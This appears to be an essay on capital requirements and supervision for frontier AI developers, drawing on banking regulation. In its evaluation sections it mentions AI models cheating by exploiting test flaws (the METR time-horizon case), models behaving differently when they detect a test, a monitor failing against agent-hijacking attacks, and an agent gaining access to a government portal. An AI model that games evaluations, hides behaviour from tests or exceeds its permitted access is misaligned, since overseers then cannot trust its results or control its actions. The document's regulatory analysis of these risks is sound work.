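The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models from theft. The Act states these duties as principles, but it uses a rule to determine who is covered, presuming that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice from July 2025 adds detail to the duties. Companies that sign it write a safety framework, set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and send the EU's AI Office a report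 on each covered model.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) criticizes the Act for tying systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A smaller model that many hospitals and banks depend on could fall outside the Act's definition, even though its failure might hit all of them at once. A capital assessment that copied the definition would miss that accumulation risk.

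California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer chooses the thresholds at which it considers a capability potentially catastrophic, and can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The federal duty of reasonable precautions that senators discussed in September 2026 would also be a principle, though it was unclear what "reasonable" would mean. According to Reuters, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was meeting the duty and could send government auditors to test its products.

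Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own frameworks before these laws existed. The developer typically tests its models for dangerous capabilities and promises stronger safeguards for any model that crosses a threshold.

| Framework | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | What can follow from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office | More safeguards, limits on the model, or a fine for a breach |
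| California's SB 53 | The developer | Whatever its framework promises, or a fine for not following it |
| Developers' own frameworks | The developer | More safeguards or a delay, unless the developer changes the policy |

None of these frameworks turns a risk finding into an amount of money. Suppose a developer finds that its model could help an amateur shut down a regional power grid. The developer may have to add safeguards or hold the model back, but nobody has to estimate what the blackout would cost or whether the developer could pay. The EU can fine a model provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with €40 billion of turnover, the maximum is €1.2 billion whether its model could do €1 billion of damage or €1 trillion, and the money doesn't go to the victims.

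Part of the reason is that developers mostly measure what their models can do, not how much harm would follow. The EU's code comes closest to what a capital authority needs, because its signatories agree to model systemic risks. The authority could ask for the same analysis plus the cost of each scenario, its yearly probability, and the share of the loss that the developer could pay.

### When the developer writes the standard

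Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports.

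There is a reasonable case for the change, because if one careful developer stops and its rivals don't, the danger may be no smaller and the most careful firm loses influence. But the change also shows that the promise held only while the developer wanted to keep it, and that it gave way to competition. A capital requirement has to withstand that pressure. A bank cannot lower its own minimum capital ratio in response to a rival taking more risk.

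In a principles-based regime, a firm may choose its method, but the supervisor must take responsibility for the outcome. The supervisor should therefore give no credit for a safeguard that a developer can withdraw on its own. If a promise to pause had persuaded the supervisor to halve its estimate of the probability of a disaster, it would have to double that estimate again when the promise lapsed.

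In September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These resemble what a financial supervisor looks for inside a bank, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Although Trump called it "morally binding", a signatory is free to weaken its controls whenever a competitor does. An authority could still use the accord's controls and audits as evidence if it had its own legal power to act on what they revealed.

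### Safety cases as evidence for an add-on

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to produce one. The operator makes an overall claim, splits it into smaller claims, and backs each with tests, calculations or records. Schuett and colleagues mention safety cases as one thing a law could require from AI developers in advance.

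The format suits a capital supervisor because it shows which claims the conclusion depends on. A developer might argue that its agents are hard to hijack, that its monitoring would catch a hijacked agent, and that it could then shut the agent down within minutes. The supervisor can ask how much more likely or more costly a disaster becomes if one of those claims is false.

Touzet and colleagues observe that safety cases don't aim to estimate how likely or how severe harm would be, and argue that risk models should feed into them. The supervisor can't calculate an expected loss from a conclusion of "acceptably safe", which limits the use of safety cases in setting capital. The authority should therefore require a probability and a cost beside each important claim.

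The other weakness is that the developer writing the safety case wants to conclude that its system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long record was safe anyway. A developer that has gone several years without a serious incident could easily make the same assumption. The supervisor should start with the claim that would lead to the largest losses if it were wrong, and test that claim itself.

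Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulators should also look beyond individual models to a developer's activities as a whole, including how it guards its technical secrets and watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. Testing a finished model would not reveal these practices.

### One review, from submission to add-on

Suppose the authority uses expected shortfall at 99%, and its formula gives the illustrative developer a minimum of $5 billion. In January the developer submits its own assessment. Its recorded losses imply that it needs $3.0 billion. It then adds a scenario in which attackers hijack its agents and damage many customers' systems at once, costing $20 billion. In its safety case, the developer estimates that such an attack has a 2% chance of happening each year and that its monitoring system would miss one attack in 100. The yearly chance of the disaster is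 therefore 0.02%, and adding the scenario raises the figure to $3.4 billion. Since that is below the minimum, the developer proposes no add-on.

The supervisor's team spends two months on the submission and makes three findings.

The monitoring system runs on a copy of the model it watches, so the two may share a weakness. The team stages 40 attacks, and the monitor misses four. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. A rate of 1% is not credible, and the team uses the observed 10%.

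Usage records show that 50% more customers let agents act without approval than the developer had assumed. That raises the estimated damage from $20 billion to $30 billion.

The team estimated a 2% chance of an attack, assuming that the developer would delay any model that failed its security tests. But the developer's policy allows the chief executive to waive the delay, so the team raises its estimate to 3%.

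The table adds the findings one at a time.

| Finding | Yearly chance of the disaster | Damage | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own assessment | 0.02% | $20 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Monitor misses one attack in ten | 0.2% | $20 billion | $6.8 billion |
| More customers exposed | 0.2% | $30 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Chief executive can waive the delay | 0.3% | $30 billion | $11.7 billion |

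The authority sends the developer a draft decision requiring $11.7 billion, including an add-on of $6.7 billion, and gives it a month to reply. The developer accepts a binding condition that only the authority can waive a delay, so the team returns to 2%. The developer can't replace the monitor in a month. The final requirement is $8.8 billion, the $5 billion minimum plus an add-on of $3.8 billion.

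The add-on gives the developer a reason to fix the monitor. If capital costs the developer eight percentage points a year more than other financing, $3.8 billion of extra capital costs about $300 million a year. Suppose the developer switches to a monitor built on a different model, which misses two attacks out of 200. The true miss rate could be as high as 3.6%, so the team cautiously uses 3% instead of the observed 1%. The chance of the disaster falls to 0.06%, the capital needed falls to $4.7 billion, and the authority lifts the add-on.

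The calculation is less certain than it looks because, although the team could test the monitor and count the customers, neither side could verify the 2% chance of an attack. If that chance were 0.5%, the figure would be $4.4 billion and there would be no add-on, even with the old monitor and the higher damage. The authority should say openly that the probability is a judgment, use the same one for similar developers unless it has evidence of a difference, and let the developer appeal to somebody outside the team.

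### Starting with principles and adding rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend beginning mostly with principles, overseeing closely how developers apply them, building up the regulator's expertise urgently, and becoming more rule-based over time. Their reasoning depends on seven assumptions:

- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly;
- many safety practices are still new;
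- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators lack expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules;
- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the regulator will accept.

Most of the conditions that favor principles over detailed rules hold for capital requirements. Nobody can yet write a good rule for estimating the chance that hijacked AI agents will do $30 billion of damage, and a detailed rule written in 2024 would have covered chatbots better than agents. Firms that raise billions of dollars for computers can also tolerate some uncertainty about next year's capital add-on, though their investors will want to know how large it could be.

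The assumption about judging practices is the weakest. Northern Rock's supervisors also had only to judge a firm's practices, and they didn't. If the authority lacks the staff to challenge a developer's assessment, the principle lets the developer set its own capital requirement, and even a crude formula would protect the public better. Close oversight has to be in place from the first day, which is a reason to start with the few largest developers.

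Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements can be rules from the start. For capital, these would include the minimum, the deadlines, the definitions of usage and loss, and the event that every developer must include in its assessment. If developers set these themselves, the supervisor could not compare their answers.

Other rules can come from the reviews. If monitors built on the same model do badly at three developers in a row, the authority could rule that such a monitor earns no credit until it has passed a set number of staged attacks. Every developer would then know in advance how the authority will treat such a monitor, and the team could spend its time on newer problems. The rule would need an expiry date, because attackers and models will change and developers will learn to pass the test. It would also need to sit alongside a general duty to hold adequate resources. Without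 that duty, a developer that met every rule could refuse to hold capital against a danger that no rule mentioned.

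## Keeping the developer from steering its own figure

In the review just described, the supervisor's team found three weaknesses in the developer's assessment, but it worked mostly from material the developer had supplied. The developer keeps the usage records, runs most of the safety tests and decides which events count as incidents. It also pays more when its estimated risk goes up. The review assumed an extra financing cost of 8% a year, so every $1 billion the developer takes off its requirement saves it $80 million a year. The developer can get that saving without lying, because a risk estimate depends on dozens of choices that have more than one defensible answer.

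### Choices that need no false statement

The illustrative developer has 50 losses above $10 million in five years, a tail index α of 1.5 and a requirement of $4.6 billion. If its two largest losses were $150 million and $400 million, it could keep both out of the record of large losses. It could compensate customers for the first with discounts on next year's service, so the cost would appear as lower revenue instead of a loss. It could settle the second under 50 separate contracts at $8 million each, all below the $10 million threshold. Every entry in the accounts would be true, but the record would contain only 48 large losses, the estimate of α would rise to about 1.8, and the requirement would fall to $1.7 billion.

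The developer has similar freedom elsewhere:

- If defensible ways of fitting the tail put α anywhere between 1.3 and 1.7, the requirement can be as high as $12 billion or as low as $2.3 billion. The developer can try them all and submit the lowest.
- A formula might weight usage by autonomy, with the invented weights of 1, 10 and 50 used earlier. If 20% of usage comes from agents acting alone, a button that lets a person approve a hundred actions at once could move half of it into the "approved" category. For the developer with an average weight of 13.5, that cuts the requirement by 30%.
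- A model that completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten will probably fail a single trial, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The developer chooses how many attempts, which tools and how much time the model gets.
- A figure calculated a week before a release leaves out the new model, unless the rules count planned releases.

A firm can also appear to meet its capital requirement by overstating the capital it has. In 2011 the European Banking Authority told large banks to raise their capital ratios. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues found in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* that banks substantially inflated their reported capital by reducing the adjustments that the rules make to it, without a matching rise in equity or fall in risk. The practice varied so much between countries that they suspect national authorities of going easy on their own banks.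 A government that wants its AI developers to stay ahead of foreign rivals would be tempted to go easy on them too.

### What banks did with the same freedom

When Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, large banks moved to their own credit models one loan portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses this gradual changeover to compare estimates for companies with loans from two banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new system. Both banks estimated a company's chance of defaulting within a year, but the estimate affected the capital requirement at only one of them. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected the capital requirement were 22–29% lower, which reduced the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5–17.5%.

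The estimates were also too low compared with actual default rates. By a rough calculation, using the actual rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Yet the banks charged higher interest on loans in the new system than on those still waiting to enter it, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Underestimation was worst where banks had the most to gain, such as when they were short of capital or were lending to apparently safe companies, for which a small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital.

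An AI authority should look closely at how this happened. Behn and his co-authors found the problem in new lending. Estimates for loans made in the 12 months after the reform understated default rates by more than estimates for loans made in the 12 months before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. A bank's estimate did not drop significantly when an existing loan moved to the new system, so a supervisor who searched the files for lowered estimates would have found nothing. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and the researchers think the reform changed the incentives of the people who used them. They accept that other explanations are possible, but all of them leave the banks with too little capital for their risks.

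Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used American data to compare different banks' default estimates for the same loans. They examined 14,870 large loans that groups of banks had made together, with estimates from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same borrower. The gap between the estimates of a weakly and a strongly capitalised bank could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by 33%.

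Optimism among weakly capitalised banks probably does not fully explain the pattern. It remained after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, and it was stronger for private companies, whose finances outsiders find harder to check. The weaker banks' estimates also explained less of the interest that they charged. Against this, some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital, so they would save capital only later.

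Trading provides the most direct test, because losses soon show whether an estimate was too low. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks for 2002–2013. Each bank had estimated a daily loss that it should exceed on one day in 100, or 0.63 days a quarter. Banks exceeded their estimates on an average of 0.54 days a quarter over the whole period, slightly less than expected, but the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009.

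The crisis explains some of that rise, so the researchers also compared banks within the same quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. Banks' reported risk also responded less to recent market swings when their equity was low, which suggests they were using their discretion over how to measure volatility.

The penalty for breaches did not prevent this. It raises a bank's capital multiplier from three towards four as breaches mount over a year, but it comes later, when the bank may be able to raise money more cheaply, and it may never come if markets stay calm. Banks that had just passed the penalty threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just short of it. Begley and his co-authors reason that these banks had already suffered much of the harm from extra scrutiny and had less left to lose.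 An AI authority should therefore expect a developer's figure to be least reliable when money is short, such as after a serious accident or a failed share sale, and should not let the developer change its methods then.

### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. In January 2012 the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit four days in a row. On 30 January it switched to a new model, which immediately appeared to halve its value-at-risk, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. The bank later found that it had implemented the model incorrectly and went back to the old one.

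A Senate investigation found that traders, risk staff and analysts had often attacked the risk measures as too conservative. The office "hurriedly adopted" the alternative while the office was over its limit, according to the Senate report, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Report Reveals JP Morgan Lying Scheming Rogue Trader Quelle Surprise* (2013). Managers mostly ignored breaches of limits or ended them by raising the limit. JPMorgan's own review, published in January 2013, found a spreadsheet that divided by the sum of two numbers when its designer had meant to use their average. That mistake probably halved the measured volatility. An error that doubled the figure would have brought complaints within days, but the office wanted a lower figure.

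According to an order from the SEC, the American securities regulator, JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion on 10 May 2012. The total eventually passed $6.2 billion. The new model removed a warning while the traders were still adding to their bets, though it did not create those bets. JPMorgan earned about $21 billion that year and could bear the loss, but a developer with weaker finances might not survive a similar mistake.

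JPMorgan could defend its account of the model change because it had returned to the old model by the time it filed its quarterly report in May. Its chief financial officer therefore told the SEC that no model change had taken place within the meaning of the disclosure rules, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) reports that the bank used at least four models for the portfolio between January 2012 and April 2013.

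An AI authority could require a developer that wants to change its method to run the old and new methods side by side for six months and hold capital equal to the higher figure. The developer would also have to report every change, including any it later reverses, and could not start one while below its capital requirement. This would sometimes delay a real improvement. If capital costs 8% a year, a safe developer that holds an unnecessary $1 billion for six months loses $40 million, which seems a fair price for removing the easiest way to lower the figure.

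### The same openings in AI

Outside evaluators have as much room for judgment as banks do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model can cheat by exploiting a flaw in the test to pass without doing the task. In 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

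Both ways of scoring cheating are defensible. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work, but it has shown that it can get around a control, which matters more to a capital authority. If the authority doubled the requirement for any developer whose model had a horizon above 24 hours, the firm with a €40 billion business indicator would have to hold €6.3 billion or €12.5 billion, depending on the scoring rule. METR disclosed the whole range, but a developer running the same test for its own capital filing could submit only the 11 hours and describe its scoring rule accurately in an appendix. The authority should set the scoring rule itself and treat the rate of cheating as a separate measure of danger.

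Developers also rate the risk that their own models are misaligned, but the words they use have no agreed probabilities. One careful person might use "low" for a 0.01% chance of disaster in a year and another for a 0.2% chance. For the $20 billion scenario examined earlier, those probabilities give expected shortfalls of $3.2 billion and $6.8 billion. Even an honest developer's test results can understate the danger, because models may behave differently when they detect a test.

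The developer may also be the only party that knows an incident has happened. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal, and it told the government in September. A capital filing at the end of August could have omitted the event, and the authority would have had no way to notice.

A reporting deadline helps only if the developer does not control when the reporting period starts. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents, similar to the SEC's rules for cyber incidents. Those rules give a company four business days from when it decides that an incident is material. The company must not delay that decision unreasonably, but what counts as unreasonable is open to dispute. For AI, the period should start when an employee or an automated alarm first flags the event. The developer would report many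 false alarms and withdraw them later, but that is much better than finding out about a real incident after the capital figure is settled.

### Taking the evidence out of the developer's hands

A developer would find it harder to rewrite its history if an outside body also held the data. The developer's systems would send that body a copy of every incident report, usage total and test result as soon as it was created. The developer could add a correction but could not delete the original. In the example above, the outside body would still have the $400 million failure on file as one event, even after the developer had settled it under 50 contracts.

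If staff discuss a near miss by telephone and never open a report, the archive will omit it even if the custodian preserves every record. The authority would therefore have to specify what the systems log, and compare the archive with customers' complaints and insurance claims. An archive describing how the safeguards of every frontier model had failed would also attract thieves, so the custodian would need better security than most public bodies have.

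The developer should also file its test plan before it runs the tests, as drug companies do when they register clinical trials, and then report every run. Otherwise it can test a model in ten ways and submit only the mildest result. A filed plan makes leaving out a run a clear breach rather than a matter of opinion.

Better still, the supervisor can choose the tests. It can keep a stock of unpublished tasks, draw from it at random, and set the number of attempts. The staged attacks in the earlier review worked this way. The supervisor needs access to the model both with and without its safeguards, and it needs engineers who can get as much out of the model as a determined attacker would. Otherwise, its tests will understate what the model can do. Tasks also leak, and a developer can legitimately train its models on similar ones, so the supervisor has to keep replacing them, which is expensive.

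The design of Plosser and Santos's study suggests an easier check. The supervisor could give every developer the same written scenario, such as a hidden instruction that hijacks agents used by a specified type of customer, and ask each to estimate its probability and cost. A developer whose estimates were always the lowest would have to explain why. Britain's FSA made a similar comparison of banks in 2012, using a hypothetical portfolio of loans. Plosser and Santos warn that firms may respond by guessing what the others will report. With only five to ten developers, many of whose staff know one another, the estimates could soon converge on a number that suits them all.

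The interest rates in the German study suggest that the authority can also find evidence in the decisions a firm makes for its own benefit. If a developer says its agents could do no more than $1 billion of damage, but won't let them use its own payroll system or insists on a liability limit in every customer contract, the authority should ask why. There may be good reasons, but the people who set prices, limits and contract terms have an incentive to judge the risk accurately, and a low capital estimate is harder to defend when their decisions contradict it.

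### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor who depends on the firm for next year's contract has a reason to report favorably. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an Indian state that requires environmental audits of factories. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others recheck part of their work. Those auditors falsely reported far fewer factories as within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

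There are so few frontier developers that an authority could copy Gujarat's audit arrangement at modest expense. It could charge every developer a levy, assign the auditors itself and rotate them every few years, though qualified auditors would be as hard to find as qualified supervisors. In Gujarat, a second team could check an audit by sampling the same chimney and comparing numbers. But two competent auditors of an AI risk estimate may disagree without either being wrong, so a recheck would catch careless work more reliably than bias.

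Illinois's frontier AI law requires outside audits of the developers it covers, which goes beyond the publication and reporting duties in California's SB 53. California's auditor registry addresses a separate problem, which is that anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. The registry identifies auditors, but being listed doesn't prove competence. Legislators didn't design either measure to check a capital figure, but an authority could build on both if it chose the auditor from the registry and told the auditor which numbers to test. Trout and colleagues also want accreditation programmes for outside auditors. An insurer that would have to pay part of a loss has its own reason to check the developer's work.

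Outside evaluators embedded in the company would see more than annual auditors would. They could learn of a failed test on the day it happened, or notice that staff had run an evaluation three times and written up only one of the runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to accepting them whatever its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. Both pledges are voluntary, and each developer can refuse or later change the terms governing what the evaluators may see, publish and pass to a regulator.

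Banking shows that placing examiners inside a company isn't enough to prevent large losses. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, JPMorgan's main federal supervisor, had about 65 examiners working inside the bank, yet one of its derivatives portfolios grew until it lost billions. For an embedded evaluator's work to count in a capital decision, the law would have to guarantee access to internal models and test logs, let the evaluator report to the authority without the developer's consent, and bar the developer from ending the posting on its own. The law should also require evaluators to rotate between companies, because people who work together for years tend to adopt their colleagues' assumptions.

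### Making a low estimate costly

A penalty deters only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the saving. The add-on in the earlier review cost the developer about $300 million a year. If a developer could avoid that by leaving out a scenario, and the supervisor had a one in five chance of finding out, the penalty would have to exceed $1.5 billion. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million. The European Union's maximum for a model provider with €40 billion of turnover is €1.2 billion. At the same odds, the expected penalty is €240 million, less than a saving of €300 million. A capital floor like Basel's also reduces the temptation, by limiting how much a developer can save.

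Regulators can also base the penalty on forecasts that can be checked quickly. Each month the developer would state a number of incidents that it expects to exceed only one time in ten, and repeated breaches would raise its capital multiplier. An honest forecaster would have five or more breaches in a year about once in 230 years, while a developer whose true breach rate was 40% would have that many in more than half of all years. Evidence from bank trading suggests two changes to the Basel version. The multiplier should rise a little with every breach, so that no firm has a special reason to stay just under a threshold or to stop trying to avoid breaches once past it. The authority should also collect the extra capital within weeks, so that the developer can't delay until conditions improve. As with the quarterly forecasts, though, a developer could forecast small incidents well and still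 understate the risk of the disaster that determines most of its capital.

Employees often know which results the developer did not send to the regulator. SB 53 already protects some of them, mainly those who work on catastrophic risk, from retaliation for whistleblowing. For securities violations, the SEC also pays informants 10–30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A share of a $1.5 billion penalty would be large even for a well-paid researcher, but one who owns a large block of the company's shares may still lose money by reporting. Protection also works badly when there is nothing illegal to report. An employee who chose the lowest of ten defensible estimates has broken no rule unless the authority required the developer to submit all ten.

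Regulators can also make an executive personally responsible for the capital estimate. Britain's rules for senior managers in finance, in force since 2016, require a named person to answer for each important area, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps. Under a similar rule for AI developers, one executive would sign the estimate and risk losing part of several years' pay if it proved to rest on withheld evidence. A corporate fine falls on shareholders instead. In September 2013, JPMorgan paid regulators about $920 million over the derivatives losses, and the money came from shareholders who had already borne those losses.

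But a signature is weak evidence that a statement is accurate. American law required JPMorgan's managers to assess their disclosure controls every quarter. According to the SEC's order, they declared the controls effective in the report of 10 May 2012, which accompanied the first $2 billion loss. Executives may also protect themselves by not asking questions. The rule should hold them responsible for the results they saw and for any tests that a reasonable person in their position would have ordered.

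### Letting the developer name its own limit

Bank regulators once considered letting a bank choose its own capital figure and penalizing it if the figure proved too low. The Federal Reserve's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) set out this scheme, called pre-commitment, for public comment. A bank would state how much capital it was setting against trading losses over the next three or six months. If it lost more than that, it would pay a fine, face a higher requirement or have to restrict its trading, and the penalty would grow with the size of the excess.

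Two Federal Reserve economists, Kupiec and O'Brien, proposed the scheme, and *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (1997) models how a bank with insured deposits would respond to it. Its attraction is that the regulator doesn't need to understand the bank's model. Managers would name a figure based on what they know about how good their models are, how quickly they can sell a losing position and how far they trust their traders. They would gain nothing by steering the figure, since naming one that was too low would bring fines.

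The size of fine that this takes is easy to work out. Let k be the limit that the firm names, r the extra cost of a dollar of capital over the period, and f the fine for each dollar of loss above the limit. The firm then chooses k to minimise

cost = r × k + f × (average loss above k)

where the average includes the periods with no excess at all. Raising the limit by a dollar costs r and saves f times the chance of a breach, so the firm stops where

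chance of a breach = r / f

A regulator who wants breaches to be rare therefore has to set a high fine. The table assumes that capital costs an extra 8% a year, or 2% a quarter.

| Chance of a breach that the regulator wants | Fine for each dollar above the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 each quarter | $0.20 |
| 1 in 100 each quarter | $2 |
| 1 in 1,000 each year | $80 |

A solvent bank can pay a fine of $2 for each dollar of excess loss, but an AI developer could not pay the fine in the bottom row after a disaster. The illustrative developer would name a limit of $4.6 billion, and in years when its losses exceeded that limit, they would average about $14 billion. The fine on the excess of more than $9 billion would be roughly $740 billion. If the developer had $15 billion to lose, a $14 billion loss would leave $1 billion for the fine, or about 11 cents for each dollar of excess. The fine would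 therefore give the developer almost no incentive to name an honest limit.

The developer could also expect to go a long time without a breach even if its figure were too low. If it named $2.3 billion, half the proper figure, its yearly chance of a breach would rise from 0.1% to about 0.28%, but it would still have a 97% chance of going ten years without one. Over those years it would save nearly $1.9 billion in financing costs.

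The Federal Reserve recognised part of this difficulty in 1995, noting that a bank might not care about penalties that would come only when it became insolvent. It asked whether limiting the scheme to well-capitalised banks would be enough. *The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital* (Prescott, 1997) calculates the best schedule of fines and concludes that the proposed schedules were inefficient and might require very high fines. *Assessing the Pre‐Commitment Approach to Bank Capital Regulation* (Dowd, 2002) finds that the approach works when banks have unlimited capital and cannot fail, conditions under which it is unnecessary.

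Ten large banks tried the scheme from October 1996 to September 1997, without real penalties. Considine (1998), in *Pilot Exercise*, reported on behalf of the banks that no bank's losses had exceeded its commitment and that the approach was a viable alternative to the existing rules. The banks had generally committed significantly less than those rules would have required. They also thought that disclosure should be the only penalty for a breach.

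The trial proved very little, as Parkinson (1998), a Federal Reserve official, explained in *Commentary*. Every bank made a trading profit in all four quarters, so none would have broken its commitment even if it had committed no capital. The banks also interpreted the commitment very differently. One bank's quarterly profits were five to almost seven times its committed capital, while another's were always smaller than its commitment. Parkinson added that the right fine depends on each bank's cost of capital and investment opportunities, which regulators cannot observe. A developer's reasons for taking risks would be at least as hard to observe, particularly if it believed that finishing first would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

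Pre-commitment could still be useful for losses that a developer can survive. The illustrative developer might name a limit for its quarterly losses from ordinary incidents that it expects to exceed in one quarter out of ten, probably between $100 million and $200 million. It could afford a fine of 20 cents for each dollar of losses above that limit. Developers could make similar commitments about outcomes that aren't measured in dollars, such as how many staged attacks their monitoring will miss or how many hours they will take to tell a victim about a break-in. The fines for missing those commitments would have to be based on judgment, but the developer would still be solvent when they came due.

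Parkinson suggested a compromise for banks that would transfer to AI developers. A firm could choose a figure below the regulator's standard one but above a floor. If its losses exceeded that figure, it would return to the standard calculation, with a higher multiplier, for an extended period. An AI authority could offer this option to developers with good forecasting records as a small reward. The floor would have to be high enough to be adequate by itself, because a developer that had just lost $14 billion might not survive long enough for the higher multiplier to apply.

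## Finding the money: own funds, insurance, pools and the state

An authority that has set a requirement of, say, $5 billion must still decide what counts towards it. A developer could hold the whole sum in its own funds or buy part of the protection from insurers, investors or other developers. These options differ in price, and some of the money could disappear in the disaster it is meant to cover.

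### Which assets count

A firm's capital depends on which assets the authority lets it include. Basel's rules make a bank deduct goodwill (the amount it paid for other companies above the value of their separate assets), most other intangible assets, and any of its own shares it has bought back. These assets tend to be worth little in a failing bank.

By the same reasoning, much of an AI developer's balance sheet does not count as capital. The figures below are invented, and the 50% cut to the value of chips and buildings is a guess at how much they would lose in a hurried sale.

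| Asset | Value in the accounts | Value the authority counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term government bonds | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Chips and buildings | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| Prepaid computing | $6 billion | $0 |
| Shares in other AI companies | $3 billion | $0 |
| Goodwill and software | $1 billion | $0 |

If the developer owes $14 billion, its accounts show $16 billion of capital, but the authority would count only $2 billion.

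A developer can use prepaid computing time only while it is allowed to run its models. If a regulator halts the models after a disaster, the developer has to resell the time to other AI firms, whose own customers may be leaving. Shares in those firms would probably fall for the same reason.

The table omits the developer's own shares because they are not an asset of the developer. The developer can turn its stock market value into money only by selling new shares after the accident, at whatever price investors then offer. That price can change a lot even without an accident. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026. About a month later, after a briefing on its finances and a fall in technology shares, valuations had fallen to $1.2–1.3 trillion. A company of that size could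 probably still raise $5 billion after a bad accident, but it couldn't rely on raising $100 billion.

A developer may already have committed its cash to future spending, so the authority should subtract at least a year of such commitments before it counts cash as capital. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds of Anthropic's November listing and a planned private sale of shares at more than $107 billion. Nearly $2 billion of that is for the founders' shares, which leaves about $105 billion for the company. But Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also committed about $895.4 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. Revenue, which reached about $17 billion in the third quarter, would normally pay much of that $70 billion.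 If a regulator halted the company's models for a year, the payments would use up two-thirds of the new money.

Some accounting gains are also misleading. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and $94.3 billion of it came from financing agreements, mainly convertible notes, whose value rose with the company's. If such notes are outstanding, a disaster that halved the company's value could produce a large paper profit and increase its reported capital. Basel's rules already require banks to exclude from capital the similar gain they record when their own debt loses value because they look less likely to repay it.

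### What insurers offered in late 2026

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes their scope. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, from a general liability policy. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes only physical harm from products and completed work.

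Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April to adopt ISO's generative AI exclusions or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-year. No product from the regulated "admitted" market replaces the lost cover, according to Rosanes (2026) in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

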